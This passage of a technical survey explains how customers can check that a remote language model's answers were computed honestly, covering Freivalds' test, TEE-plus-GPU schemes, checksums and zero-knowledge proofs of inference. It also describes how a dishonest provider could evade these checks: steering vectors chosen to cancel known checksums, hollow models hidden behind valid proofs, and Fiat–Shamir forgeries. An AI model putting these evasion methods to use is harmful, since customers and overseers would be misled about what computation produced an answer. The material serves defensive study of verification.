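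All of these measures still require trusting whoever controls physical access to the machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, while De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access. Such a list helps a lot if a customer trusts a large cloud provider's physical security and worries about impostors, but little if the customer worries about the provider itself. In a volunteer network, the machines are in strangers' homes, where no organisation can vouch for physical security, so the verifier has to check the computation itself.

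## Random and checksum tests of matrix multiplication

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard test in 1977. The machine doing the multiplication needs no special hardware, so the test also works on strangers' home computers.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose a worker returns a matrix $C$ and claims that it equals $AB$, where all three matrices are $n$ by $n$. The verifier draws a random vector $r$ and compares $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. This test uses three matrix-vector products, which take $3n^2$ multiplications in total, while the usual way of computing $AB$ takes $n^3$.

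For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the worker change the top-right entry of the product to 5. With $r=(3,2)$, the verifier computes $Br=(6,7)$ and $A(Br)=(20,46)$. But $Cr=(22,46)$, so the verifier rejects. The gap of 2 is the size of the error, 1, times the second entry of $r$. This wrong product therefore passes only if the second entry of $r$ is zero.

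The same reasoning gives the soundness error for any wrong product. Let all numbers be integers modulo a prime $p$, which form a finite field of $p$ elements, and let $E=C-AB$. The test passes exactly when $Er=0$. If $C$ is wrong, some row $e$ of $E$ has a nonzero entry $e_j$, and passing requires

$$e_1r_1+e_2r_2+\dots+e_nr_n=0.$$

Exactly one value of $r_j$ solves this equation, whatever the other entries of $r$ are. The verifier draws $r_j$ from $p$ equally likely values, so a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$. Repeating the test $k$ times with independent vectors lowers this bound to $1/p^k$. In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes.

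### What the test costs

In a language model, $A$ holds the activations and $B$ is a weight matrix. Take 1,000 tokens with activations of 8,192 entries, in a 1,000 by 8,192 matrix $X$, and a weight matrix $W$ of 8,192 by 8,192. The worker's product $Y=XW$ takes

$$1{,}000\times 8{,}192\times 8{,}192\approx 67\text{ billion}$$

multiplications. The weights don't change between requests, so the verifier can compute $Wr$ once, for 67 million multiplications, and store it. After that, computing $Yr$ and $X(Wr)$ takes about 8 million each. The total of 16 million is about 4,000 times less than the product.

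Storing $Wr$ matters even more during generation, when the worker multiplies $W$ by a single token's activation. That product takes 67 million multiplications, while checking it with a stored $Wr$ takes about 16,000. With a fresh $r$, the verifier would first have to compute $Wr$, which takes as long as the product itself.

Counting multiplications understates the test's relative running time on a GPU, because GPUs are much less efficient at multiplying a matrix by a few vectors than by another large matrix. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the test on an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, without stored products. The ten repetitions took 185% as long as the matrix multiplication for matrices of size 1,024, 8.1% for size 4,096 and 0.5% for size 32,768. In BF16, the multiplication runs faster, and the overhead at the largest size rose to 2.7%.

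### Why the worker must not know the vector

If the worker knows $r$, it can choose an error that passes. With $r=(1,1)$, an error row of $(1,-1)$ passes because its dot product with $r$ is zero. A worker that wants to add a steering vector $\alpha v$ to a product with 8,192 columns only has to satisfy one equation, $v\cdot r=0$, in 8,192 unknowns, so it can choose $v$ almost freely.

The verifier can prevent this by drawing $r$ after the worker has committed to its product. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses this order, and its proof of the $1/p$ bound depends on it. Alternatively, the verifier can keep one $r$ permanently secret, which lets it store $Wr$. Doing without randomness isn't practical. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) concludes that a test that uses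 no randomness and is correct on every input takes a number of operations that grows with the same power of $n$ as multiplication.

A secret $r$ becomes less safe the more the verifier reuses it. Over $m$ checks with the same $r$, the chance that at least one wrong product passes can be $m$ times as high as for a single check. A worker that faces no consequences for failing can keep trying errors until one passes. Because the test is linear, every multiple of that error will also pass on all later requests. The verifier should therefore replace $r$, and preferably the worker, after the first failure.

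### Integers or a tolerance

Floating-point rounding makes honestly computed products fail an exact test. One solution is quantisation, replacing the numbers with integers. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) multiplied weights and inputs by $2^8$, rounded them, and calculated modulo $2^{24}-3$, a prime large enough for the values in its image-recognition models. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5%. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) quantised language models afresh before each product. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

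The alternative is to keep floating-point numbers and accept small differences. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, draw the entries of $r$ from a normal distribution. If the largest error in any row of the product has length $\sigma$, the probability that it passes with tolerance $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)-1,$$

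where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times as long as the tolerance passes one test with a probability of up to 8%, and ten independent tests with a probability of about one in 100 billion. An error exactly as long as the tolerance can pass ten tests 2% of the time, and much smaller errors nearly always pass. *Kernel Contracts* found the same pattern in practice. With 20 repetitions, the test detected every single-entry error of at least 1.5 times its threshold and none of half the threshold or less.

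The verifier can set the tolerance from honest runs. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses three times the largest difference seen in correct products. In its example, a corrupted product differed by 0.0020 against a tolerance of 0.0006. But with a normally distributed $r$, the test measures only the length of an error, so it also tends to miss the coordinated shift described earlier, which makes the total error only about 40% longer than honest rounding alone. If the tolerance is three standard deviations of the honest result, a vector with this shift passes a single test about 97% of the time. Quantisation solves this problem because any change to an integer product counts as an error.

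Checking the result before the GPU rounds it also helps. GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, then round the total to 16 bits when they store it. *V-ABFT* (2026) estimates that checks in BF16 should allow for a rounding error of about 0.8%, however long the sum. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) therefore checks the 32-bit result before rounding. On an H100, the extra memory traffic adds about 11% to the multiplication time for sums of 4,096 terms and 3% for sums of 14,336.

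### Slalom: a TEE that checks a GPU

Tramèr and Boneh's system, Slalom, introduced the approach of having a TEE hand the matrix products to a fast, untrusted GPU and check the results. The TEE keeps $r$ and the stored products $Wr$ secret. It also computes everything between the matrix products, because Freivalds' test works only for linear operations. In VGG16, an image classifier, operations other than matrix products made up about 1.5% of the computation.

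Slalom tests each layer twice, which gives an attacker less than a one in 22 billion chance of getting any wrong result through a 50-layer network. With Intel's SGX and a desktop GPU, it processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as SGX alone in the main tests. When it also hid the inputs from the GPU, by adding a random vector whose product with $W$ it had computed in advance, it was 4 to 11 times as fast. Part of the gain came from storing $Wr$ instead of $W$, which cut VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36, because SGX could then protect only 128 megabytes. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as SGX, so Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed.

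This design stops the tampering that a partly protected server allows. A product fails the test if the GPU has added a steering vector to it. Once a product passes, the TEE applies the next operations itself, so each layer starts from a checked activation. But the guarantee depends on the TEE keeping $r$ secret. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory, as in the recent attacks on server hardware, could learn $r$ and choose errors that pass.

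### Softmax and the other steps between products

Slalom's split of work between the GPU and the TEE suits transformers less well than image classifiers because the softmax in attention is a bottleneck. Normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer, and the feed-forward activation functions work on one token at a time and take little computation. But attention runs in several parallel "heads", and for a 6,000-token prompt each head produces a 6,000 by 6,000 matrix of scores. In Slalom's design, the GPU sends every such matrix to the TEE and waits for it to return the softmax, a matrix of the same size.

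Chen and colleagues leave softmax's exponentials on the GPU and check them with a different test. For scores $s_i$, the GPU returns values $y_i$ that should equal $e^{s_i}$. The TEE picks secret whole numbers $a_i$ and checks that

$$\log\prod_i y_i^{a_i}=\sum_i a_i s_i$$

within a tolerance. This takes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. The TEE can compute the right-hand side from the queries and keys (a query is the vector that attention compares with each key), so the test covers the scores as well. If several values are wrong, their errors cancel with a probability of at most one in $N$, where $N$ is the number of possible values for each $a_i$.

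Attention then multiplies the softmax weights by the matrix of stored value vectors. Unlike $W$, this matrix grows with each new token, but the TEE can keep its product with $r$ up to date by computing one dot product per token.

Chen and colleagues tested the new design on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H20 GPU, with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For 6,000-token prompts, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as Slalom's division of work between the TEE and the GPU. For 10,000-token answers, it generated each token 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast. Running the whole model inside the TEE took only 2.2 to 3.2 times as long as the new design, so on long answers Slalom's division was slower than not using the GPU at all.

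The TEE-plus-GPU design is most useful for GPUs that lack a confidential mode, but it also detects a faulty GPU's arithmetic errors, which confidential mode does not.

### Checks on the customer's own computer

Merbaum and colleagues do not use a TEE. The server runs the model and sends the matrix products to the customer's computer, which recomputes the steps in between and checks the products. They also avoid a permanent secret, which they note leaks over repeated queries.

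Their starting point is a spot check of a few random entries of the product $y=Mx$. This is quick because each entry involves only one row of $M$, but it would usually miss a single wrong entry. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, a public matrix $G$ that spreads any error over at least a fraction $\delta$ of a longer vector. Anyone can compute $Q=G^\top M$ in advance, so the customer needs to trust nobody for it. For each check, the customer draws $t$ fresh random positions and tests a random combination of them. In a field of $q$ elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most

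$$(1-\delta)^t+\frac{1}{q-1}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, $t=200$ and a 31-bit field, for instance, this is about one in a billion.

With this method, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU received 24 to 33. Both had a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, much faster than most homes have. Merbaum and colleagues also report speedups of 81 to 270 times over running Qwen3-32B locally, but that model didn't fit in either computer's memory, so the local runs were exceptionally slow.

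Storing the precomputed data is a bottleneck for this method. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that needs only 179 megabytes on the customer's device for Llama 2 70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. But customers have to trust that two servers don't collude, and they rely on verification data that the model's owner publishes.

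LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* checks answers afterwards. The provider commits to a record of its computation, and the verifier later asks it to open selected tokens and layers. The verifier tests the large matrix products using a secret vector for each type of weight matrix. These tests can be exact because the tested models use 8-bit integers for weights and activations. The verifier also recomputes the smaller steps exactly, but it can only approximate attention, which GPUs compute in floating point. Its attention results differed from the GPU's by 8 or 9 integer steps in the worst case, though over 99.8% of entries were within one. An attacker could hide a small change within this margin.

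Recording the computation slowed generation by 12 to 14%, not counting the work of finalising the commitment. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, reports that a routine check of Llama 70B, covering only ten layers, takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. A full check takes about 10 milliseconds for a single token.

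All these methods require the weights or trusted data computed from them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, because the verifier can't multiply a hash by $r$. Customers of a closed model would need a cryptographic proof or help from someone who holds the weights.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong results without raising an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that it can bypass the error-correcting codes that protect memory.

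The best public figures on silent data corruption come from training. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and that it occurred every week or two while Google trained Gemini. *Kernel Contracts* gives the Llama figure as six interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. This is roughly one per 400 GPU-years, or one every 50 years on average for a server with eight GPUs. The true rate is probably higher, because the count includes only faults that somebody noticed.

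The average is also misleading because a few defective machines cause many of the errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found silent corruption on about one in 1,000 machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested machines that a cloud provider had already flagged as faulty. Even on these machines, few values were wrong on average, but some were wrong by large factors. A customer whose requests go to such a machine could repeatedly receive altered activations.

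### Checksums that find and repair faults

In 1984 Huang and Abraham proposed algorithm-based fault tolerance, which uses checksums (sums of a matrix's rows or columns) to detect and correct such errors. In the $2\times2$ example, adding the two rows of $A$ gives $(4,6)$, and multiplying this by $B$ gives $(14,12)$, which should equal the column sums of the product. The wrong product has column sums of $(14,13)$, so its second column contains an error of 1.

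A second checksum locates the row. It adds the rows after multiplying the first by 1, the second by 2, and so on. The expected sums are $(24,20)$ and the actual ones are $(24,21)$, so the second column is again off by 1. Dividing this difference by the one from the first checksum gives $1/1=1$, so the error is in row 1. Subtracting 1 from that entry restores the correct value of 4.

The division fails if the fault produces infinity or an invalid number, and a single such value can spread through an entire attention result. Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the method to these cases in *ATTNChecker*. They injected faults while training four small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Their system detected and corrected all the infinite, invalid and nearly infinite values, and slowed training by 7% on average. This result doesn't cover small errors within the rounding tolerance,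 and they didn't measure inference.

### Why fixed checksums don't stop an attacker

A checksum is Freivalds' test with a vector that everyone knows, such as $(1,1,\dots,1)$ or $(1,2,\dots,n)$. Faults don't depend on the vector, so they rarely cancel in both sums, and a single wrong entry never does. An attacker can make them cancel deliberately. Suppose each row of the product belongs to one token. The attacker adds a steering vector $v$ to the first token's row, subtracts $2v$ from the second and adds $v$ to the third. Both column checksums stay the same:

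$$1-2+1=0,\qquad 1\times1-2\times2+3\times1=0.$$

Checksums along the rows don't help much either, because they only require the entries of $v$ to satisfy two known equations, which leaves 4,094 of 4,096 dimensions free. Secret random multipliers would take about as many operations and would catch these errors, provided the checking code runs on a machine the attacker doesn't control. Fault-tolerance systems such as ATTNChecker run their checks on the same GPU as the multiplication, where an intruder or operator can turn them off.

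## Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference lets customers check an answer even from a closed model, whose weights they can't see. The worker computes the proof, a file of a few hundred kilobytes to tens of megabytes, and sends it with the answer or some minutes later. The verifier runs a short program on the file to find out whether the agreed model turns this prompt into this answer, without rerunning the model or trusting the worker's hardware.

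### Turning an answer into a statement

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual setup. The provider publishes the model's architecture $A$ (the number, type and size of its layers) and a commitment $\mathrm{Com}(W)$ to its secret weights. Then, acting as the prover, it shows for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that there are weights $W$ that match the commitment and make $A$ output $y$ when given $x$.

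Most proof systems calculate with integers modulo a prime, so the provider first quantises the model. Suppose it multiplies every number by 256 and rounds. Then 0.37 becomes 95 and 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 36,480, contains the factor of 256 twice, so the model has to divide by 256 and round down. Ordinary division with rounding doesn't exist in modular arithmetic. The prover therefore supplies the quotient 142 and the remainder 128, and proves that

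$$36{,}480 = 256\times 142 + 128 \quad\text{and}\quad 0\le 128<256.$$

The result, 142/256, is about 0.555, as expected. Both the equation and the inequality are necessary, because without the inequality a dishonest prover could choose any quotient and compute a remainder that satisfies the equation.

Cryptographers call such conditions constraints and the whole collection a circuit. A circuit for a language model has constraints for every matrix product, rescaling and exponential, and for the choice of token. If the model always takes the top-scoring token, the prover shows that no other score is higher. If it samples, Gong and colleagues have the provider commit to the random seed, which makes the choice reproducible. *JSTprove* (2025) describes software that automates the whole process of quantising the model, building the circuit, computing the intermediate values and producing the proof.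 So far it supports only convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images.

### Why the proof covers every activation

With $M_\ell$ now standing for a single layer and $S$ for the choice of tokens, the constraints form a chain:

$$h_1=M_1(h_0),\quad h_2=M_2(h_1),\quad\dots,\quad h_L=M_L(h_{L-1}),\quad y=S(h_L).$$

The prompt fixes $h_0$ and the commitment fixes the weights. With integer arithmetic and a fixed rounding rule, only one value of each activation satisfies the chain. The verifier sees none of these values, but a valid proof shows that they exist and lead to $y$. If the worker adds a steering vector after layer 10, $h_{10}$ no longer equals $M_{10}(h_9)$, and the worker cannot produce a valid proof for an answer that the steering changed.

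The proof covers the transcript, not the run that produced it. Providers usually compute it afterwards, in a second pass over the finished text. The proof therefore does not reveal tampering that changed no tokens, though such tampering did not affect that answer.

### The sumcheck protocol

A verifier can't go through billions of constraints one at a time. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of zeros and ones. Take

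$$g(x_1,x_2)=1+2x_1+5x_1x_2$$

and calculate modulo 101. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 8, so the sum is 13.

1. The prover claims a sum of 13. It adds up over $x_2$ only and sends the resulting polynomial, $s_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=2+9X$.
2. The verifier checks that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)=2+11=13$. It draws a random number, say 7, and computes $s_1(7)=65$. The prover now has to show that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=65$.
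3. The prover sends $s_2(X)=g(7,X)=15+35X$.
4. The verifier checks that $s_2(0)+s_2(1)=15+50=65$, draws another random number, say 4, and computes $s_2(4)=155$, which is 54 modulo 101.
5. The verifier evaluates $g(7,4)$ itself. It also gets 54 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a sum of 14. It can't send $2+9X$, because that would fail the first check, so it sends $2+10X$. At 7 this gives 72 instead of 65, and the prover has to defend another false sum. It sends $15+42X$, which passes because $15+57=72$. At 4 this gives 183, or 82 modulo 101. The verifier computes 54 and rejects.

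The prover escapes only if a random number falls where its false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the chance is at most 1/101 per round. For $n$ variables and polynomials of degree $d$ in each, the soundness error is at most

$$\frac{nd}{p}.$$

With 30 variables, the sum-check protocol can verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. If the polynomial has degree 2 in each variable and the field has about $2^{128}$ elements, the probability that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most roughly $2^{-122}$.

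### Sumcheck for matrix products

A matrix product is a collection of sums, so sumcheck suits it well. The prover first turns each matrix into a polynomial that gives the matrix's entries when its variables are 0 or 1. For the matrices in the example of Freivalds' test, with rows and columns numbered from 0, these are

$$\tilde A(i,k)=1+2i+k,\quad \tilde B(k,j)=2-k-2j+3kj,\quad \tilde C(i,j)=4+6i-2ij.$$

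The verifier picks a random point outside the matrix, say $i=2$ and $j=3$, where $\tilde C$ is 4. If the product is right, the sum over $k$ has to match:

$$\tilde A(2,0)\,\tilde B(0,3)+\tilde A(2,1)\,\tilde B(1,3)=5\times(-4)+6\times4=4.$$

If the worker changes the top-right entry of $C$ from 4 to 5, the polynomial for $C$ equals 1 at this point and the test fails. Like Freivalds' test, this test checks one random combination instead of the whole matrix.

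For a matrix product with an inner dimension of 8,192, or $2^{13}$, the sum over $k$ takes 13 rounds of sumcheck. At the end, the verifier needs one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$. If $B$ holds the weights, the prover sends the value with a short proof that it is consistent with $\mathrm{Com}(W)$, so the verifier never needs the weights. If $A$ holds the activations that entered the layer, the value becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the prover must prove next. The proof continues backwards through the model to the prompt, which the verifier knows. This is the idea of the GKR protocol (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum), and it needs no commitment to the activations in between.

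*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al., 2025) uses Justin Thaler's version of sumcheck for matrix products, which adds little to the prover's operation count. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, the product itself takes 67 billion multiplications, and the sumcheck adds only a few operations for each of the 84 million entries in the three matrices. But GPUs do low-precision products far faster than arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the prover also has to handle the steps that are not matrix products.

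### Lookup tables for softmax

Sumcheck needs low-degree polynomials, so it can't directly handle the exponentials in softmax. Instead, the prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) builds an inference system around such lookup arguments, with benchmarks on GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and a much smaller model.

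Take a table with $e^0=1$, $e^1\approx3$ and $e^2\approx7$, and suppose the model needed the exponentials of 1, 2 and 1. The verifier draws a random $\beta$ and turns each pair $(x,y)$ into the single number $x+\beta y$. Let $f_i$ be these numbers for the pairs used, $t_j$ those for the rows of the table, and $m_j$ how often the model used row $j$, here 0, 2 and 1 times. For a second random number $\alpha$, the prover shows that

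$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\alpha-f_i}=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{\alpha-t_j}.$$

If a prover claims that the exponential of 1 is 4, the left side contains a fraction that no row on the right can match. The two sides can then agree at only a few values of $\alpha$, and the verifier is very unlikely to draw one. The same method checks inequalities. To show that a remainder lies between 0 and 255, the prover looks it up in a table of those 256 numbers.

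Tables have to stay small. A table for all 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have over 4 billion. For exponentials, the prover can split the input into two parts and use a small table for each, because $e^{a+b}=e^ae^b$. It then divides each exponential by their sum, using a quotient and a remainder as in rescaling.

The number of lookups grows with the square of the text length. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every attention head computes about 500,000 scores, one for each pair of a token with itself or an earlier token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so the prover has to prove that about 512 million exponentials are correct, or about 51 billion for 10,000 tokens. This is one reason current systems limit text length.

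### Joining the proofs of separate layers

A single proof of a large model is hard to divide among machines, so *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. To link the proofs, the prover commits to the activations at every layer boundary. The proof for layer 20 shows that commitment $c_{19}$ contains some vector $h$ and that $c_{20}$ contains $M_{20}(h)$. The proof for layer 21 starts from $c_{20}$. If the verifier finds the same commitment in both proofs, layer 20's output is layer 21's input. The verifier learns nothing about $h$ as long as the commitments include random strings.

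This arrangement would suit a pipeline because the workers could prove their own layers in parallel, and a missing or invalid proof would identify the worker responsible. However, the verifier has to check all the layers. If it tests only 8 of 32 at random, a worker that tampers with one layer escapes detection three times out of four.

Total proof size also grows with the number of proofs. *ZKTorch* (2025) merges the proofs of standard building blocks by accumulation, which replaces many checks with one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) goes further with recursion, where each proof shows that the verifier would have accepted the previous ones. The final proof is the same size however many layers it covers, and the paper applies this method to a version of DeepSeek. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write proofs for individual operators once and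 reuse them across model architectures.

### What the proofs cost

Early work dealt with very small networks. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used an interactive proof for networks of three and four layers that recognised digits and speech sounds. The method handled only additions and multiplications, so it excluded softmax. This restriction did little harm on the digits, where the network reached 99.4% accuracy.

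zkLLM extended these proofs to language models in 2024. Gong and colleagues report that it proved inference for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and that zkGPT did so for GPT-2 in about 25 seconds. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 185 and 279 times as fast as two earlier systems. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that zkGPT covers only part of the work for a single token and that zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax. They present their own system as the first to prove complete answers efficiently. Their system competes with the ones they criticise, but the distinction between partial and complete proofs matters because the worker can tamper with any step a proof leaves out.

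Two much faster systems appeared in the second half of 2026. The start-up Attestable published early results in August, which the consultancy noze examined in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give its measurements. The DeepProve figures in the table come from Lagrange Labs' own page for the software, *DeepProve*.

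| System | Model | Tokens | Prover's hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13B parameters | – | GPU | Under 15 min | About 200 KB | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 1 | – | About 25 s | – | – |
| Xie, Lu and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 CPU core | 150 s | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 512 | 24 CPU cores | 7.6 min | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 s |
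| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 512 | 24 CPU cores | 19 min | 27 MiB | 4.3 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 16,000 | 1 H100 | About 5 min | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 | 1 H100, 24 CPU cores | 3.7 min for 24 requests | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |

*Proofs of language model inference. Attestable's proving time follows from its rate of 53 tokens per second; its proof sizes and verification times span several tests.*

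The rows use different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The figures vary even for one system. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, two to three times the rates on the software's page. They also report 1,855 tokens per minute with the work spread over several machines.

FlashProve allows the best comparison with ordinary inference. Its baseline is vLLM running the same model on eight H100s with 8-bit numbers. Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as the baseline, and about 94 times as much at vLLM's heaviest load. To prove every answer, a provider would need 70 to 95 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving only one answer in a hundred would still roughly double its hardware. noze calculated a similar ratio, 75, from published timings of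 a small network, although the paper with those timings reports a thousandfold slowdown.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 111 tokens per second, FlashProve takes 9 seconds, which is about 5,700 times faster, though the hardware may have differed. Part of the gain comes from the model's design. Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the prover's work grows with the smaller number. FlashProve also proves finished transcripts in batches, much as prefill processes known text in parallel. It streams the weights from about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so a single GPU is enough.

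Batching delays the proof. Razzaq gives a rate of 17.4 tokens per second for a single request, so proving a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute on its own. In a batch of 24, it takes nearly four minutes. A customer who acts on the answer immediately learns of tampering too late to prevent the damage. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than in a long document or an agent's working history. The one-off work of committing to the weights is small by comparison, since it takes 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests.

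Attestable's proofs cover texts 16 times as long. If Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, the company's rate of 53 tokens per second would mean proving about as much computation per second as FlashProve's 111, so the rate is plausible. But noze found that the company had not named its proof system, published a soundness analysis or released anything outsiders could use to repeat the benchmarks. Its claim of 100 bits of security therefore has no independent support.

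### What quantisation does to the answer

In *DeepProve*'s tests with 12-bit numbers, GPT-2's quantised results had a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% with the floating-point ones. Lagrange Labs describes this as preserving accuracy, and for the quality of the text it may well be. But for two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 99.6% allows a relative distance of

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.996)}\approx 9\%,$$

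more than Cankaya measured between two versions of CUDA. Differences of that size can easily flip a token. The provider therefore has to serve the quantised model that it proves, or at least take each token from it. If it serves a floating-point model and proves an integer copy, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who study proofs of training, also point out that the earlier systems prove a finite-field version of the model, not the native BF16 computation. Newer systems come closer to the native computation. Attestable reports that it proves the nonlinear steps in floating point and converts only the matrix products to 8-bit integers. FlashProve's tests used the publicly available 4-bit weights of Maverick.

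### Proofs that hide the weights and proofs that don't

A proof can be short and sound without keeping anything secret. In the sumcheck example, the message $2+9X$ reveals something about $g$, and over many requests such messages could leak information about the weights. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that people often call all these systems "ZK", short for zero-knowledge, even though some only verify a computation. A zero-knowledge proof adds random masks to its messages and commitments, so the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

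Masking can add little to the prover's work. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to a family of hash-based proof systems with about 3% more work by the prover. Most of the work in a zero-knowledge proof therefore goes into proving the computation itself. VEIL's security rests on thirty pages of new arguments that had not been peer reviewed, so the team had Claude formalise the main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

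If the weights are public, a provider can leave out the masks, but the rest of the proof's overhead is hard to justify when faster methods exist. With Merbaum and colleagues' matrix checks, a laptop can verify a Llama 4 model of the same size while the server does little more than run it. The one advantage a proof still has is that anyone can check it later, including a court or a regulator who wasn't there when the customer drew the random numbers.

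### Valid proofs for the wrong weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that an answer was computed with the weights the provider committed to, but if those weights are secret, it doesn't show what they contain. A provider can build a steering vector into the weights before committing to them, and its proofs will still be valid. Anyone can check a commitment to public weights by recomputing it from the published file. If the weights are secret, someone the customers trust has to inspect them and confirm that they match the commitment. Without that inspection, customers know only that the model hasn't changed since the provider committed to it.

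Gong and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this gap. A provider advertises a large model but embeds a small one in its architecture. To fake depth, the provider sets the output matrices of a layer's attention and feed-forward parts to zero. In the sum $x_\ell=x_{\ell-1}+a_\ell+m_\ell$, both $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are then zero, and the vector passes through unchanged. A provider could declare 80 layers, leave 60 of them empty and compute only the other 20 to serve answers. A second construction widens the activations but confines the signal to a small part of them. In both cases the proofs are valid because the declared model with these weights does produce the answers, and the zero-knowledge property hides the zeros.

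The attack exploits the mistaken assumption that a proof of correct inference also shows how much computation went into it. Gong and colleagues found this assumption in explanations from the hardware-wallet maker Ledger and the market-data site CoinGecko. They stress that the proof system is not at fault. The attack doesn't apply when the weights are public, and tests of the model's behaviour might expose a provider that exaggerates greatly.

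### Challenges from a hash function

The sumcheck protocol as described needs a conversation, because the verifier has to draw each random number after the prover has sent its polynomial. Practical systems avoid the conversation with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes the random numbers, or challenges, by hashing everything so far:

$$r_1=H(\text{statement},s_1),\qquad r_2=H(\text{statement},s_1,s_2).$$

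The verifier recomputes the hashes. A prover that changes $s_1$ gets a new $r_1$, so it can't choose a polynomial to suit a challenge it already knows.

The hash has to include the whole statement. If it covers only $s_1$ and $s_2$, the dishonest prover in the example can send its false polynomials, receive the challenges 7 and 4, and then look for a different $g$ with $g(7,4)=82$. Many polynomials satisfy this equation, and the proof is valid for any of them that the prover can present as the statement. Cryptographers call this mistake weak Fiat–Shamir. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) examines how it leaves implementations of modern proof systems short of their theoretical security.

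Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that false proofs are possible even when the hash covers everything. They attacked proof systems of the GKR type. In outline, the program whose execution the prover is proving contains a copy of the hash function. It computes the coming challenge in advance and arranges its output so that the true result and a false one agree exactly where the verifier will look. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a forum post, lists three conditions that make this possible:

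- The proof system accepts general-purpose programs.
- GKR doesn't require the prover to commit to the intermediate values.
- The prover's private input is large enough to hold a hash or a commitment.

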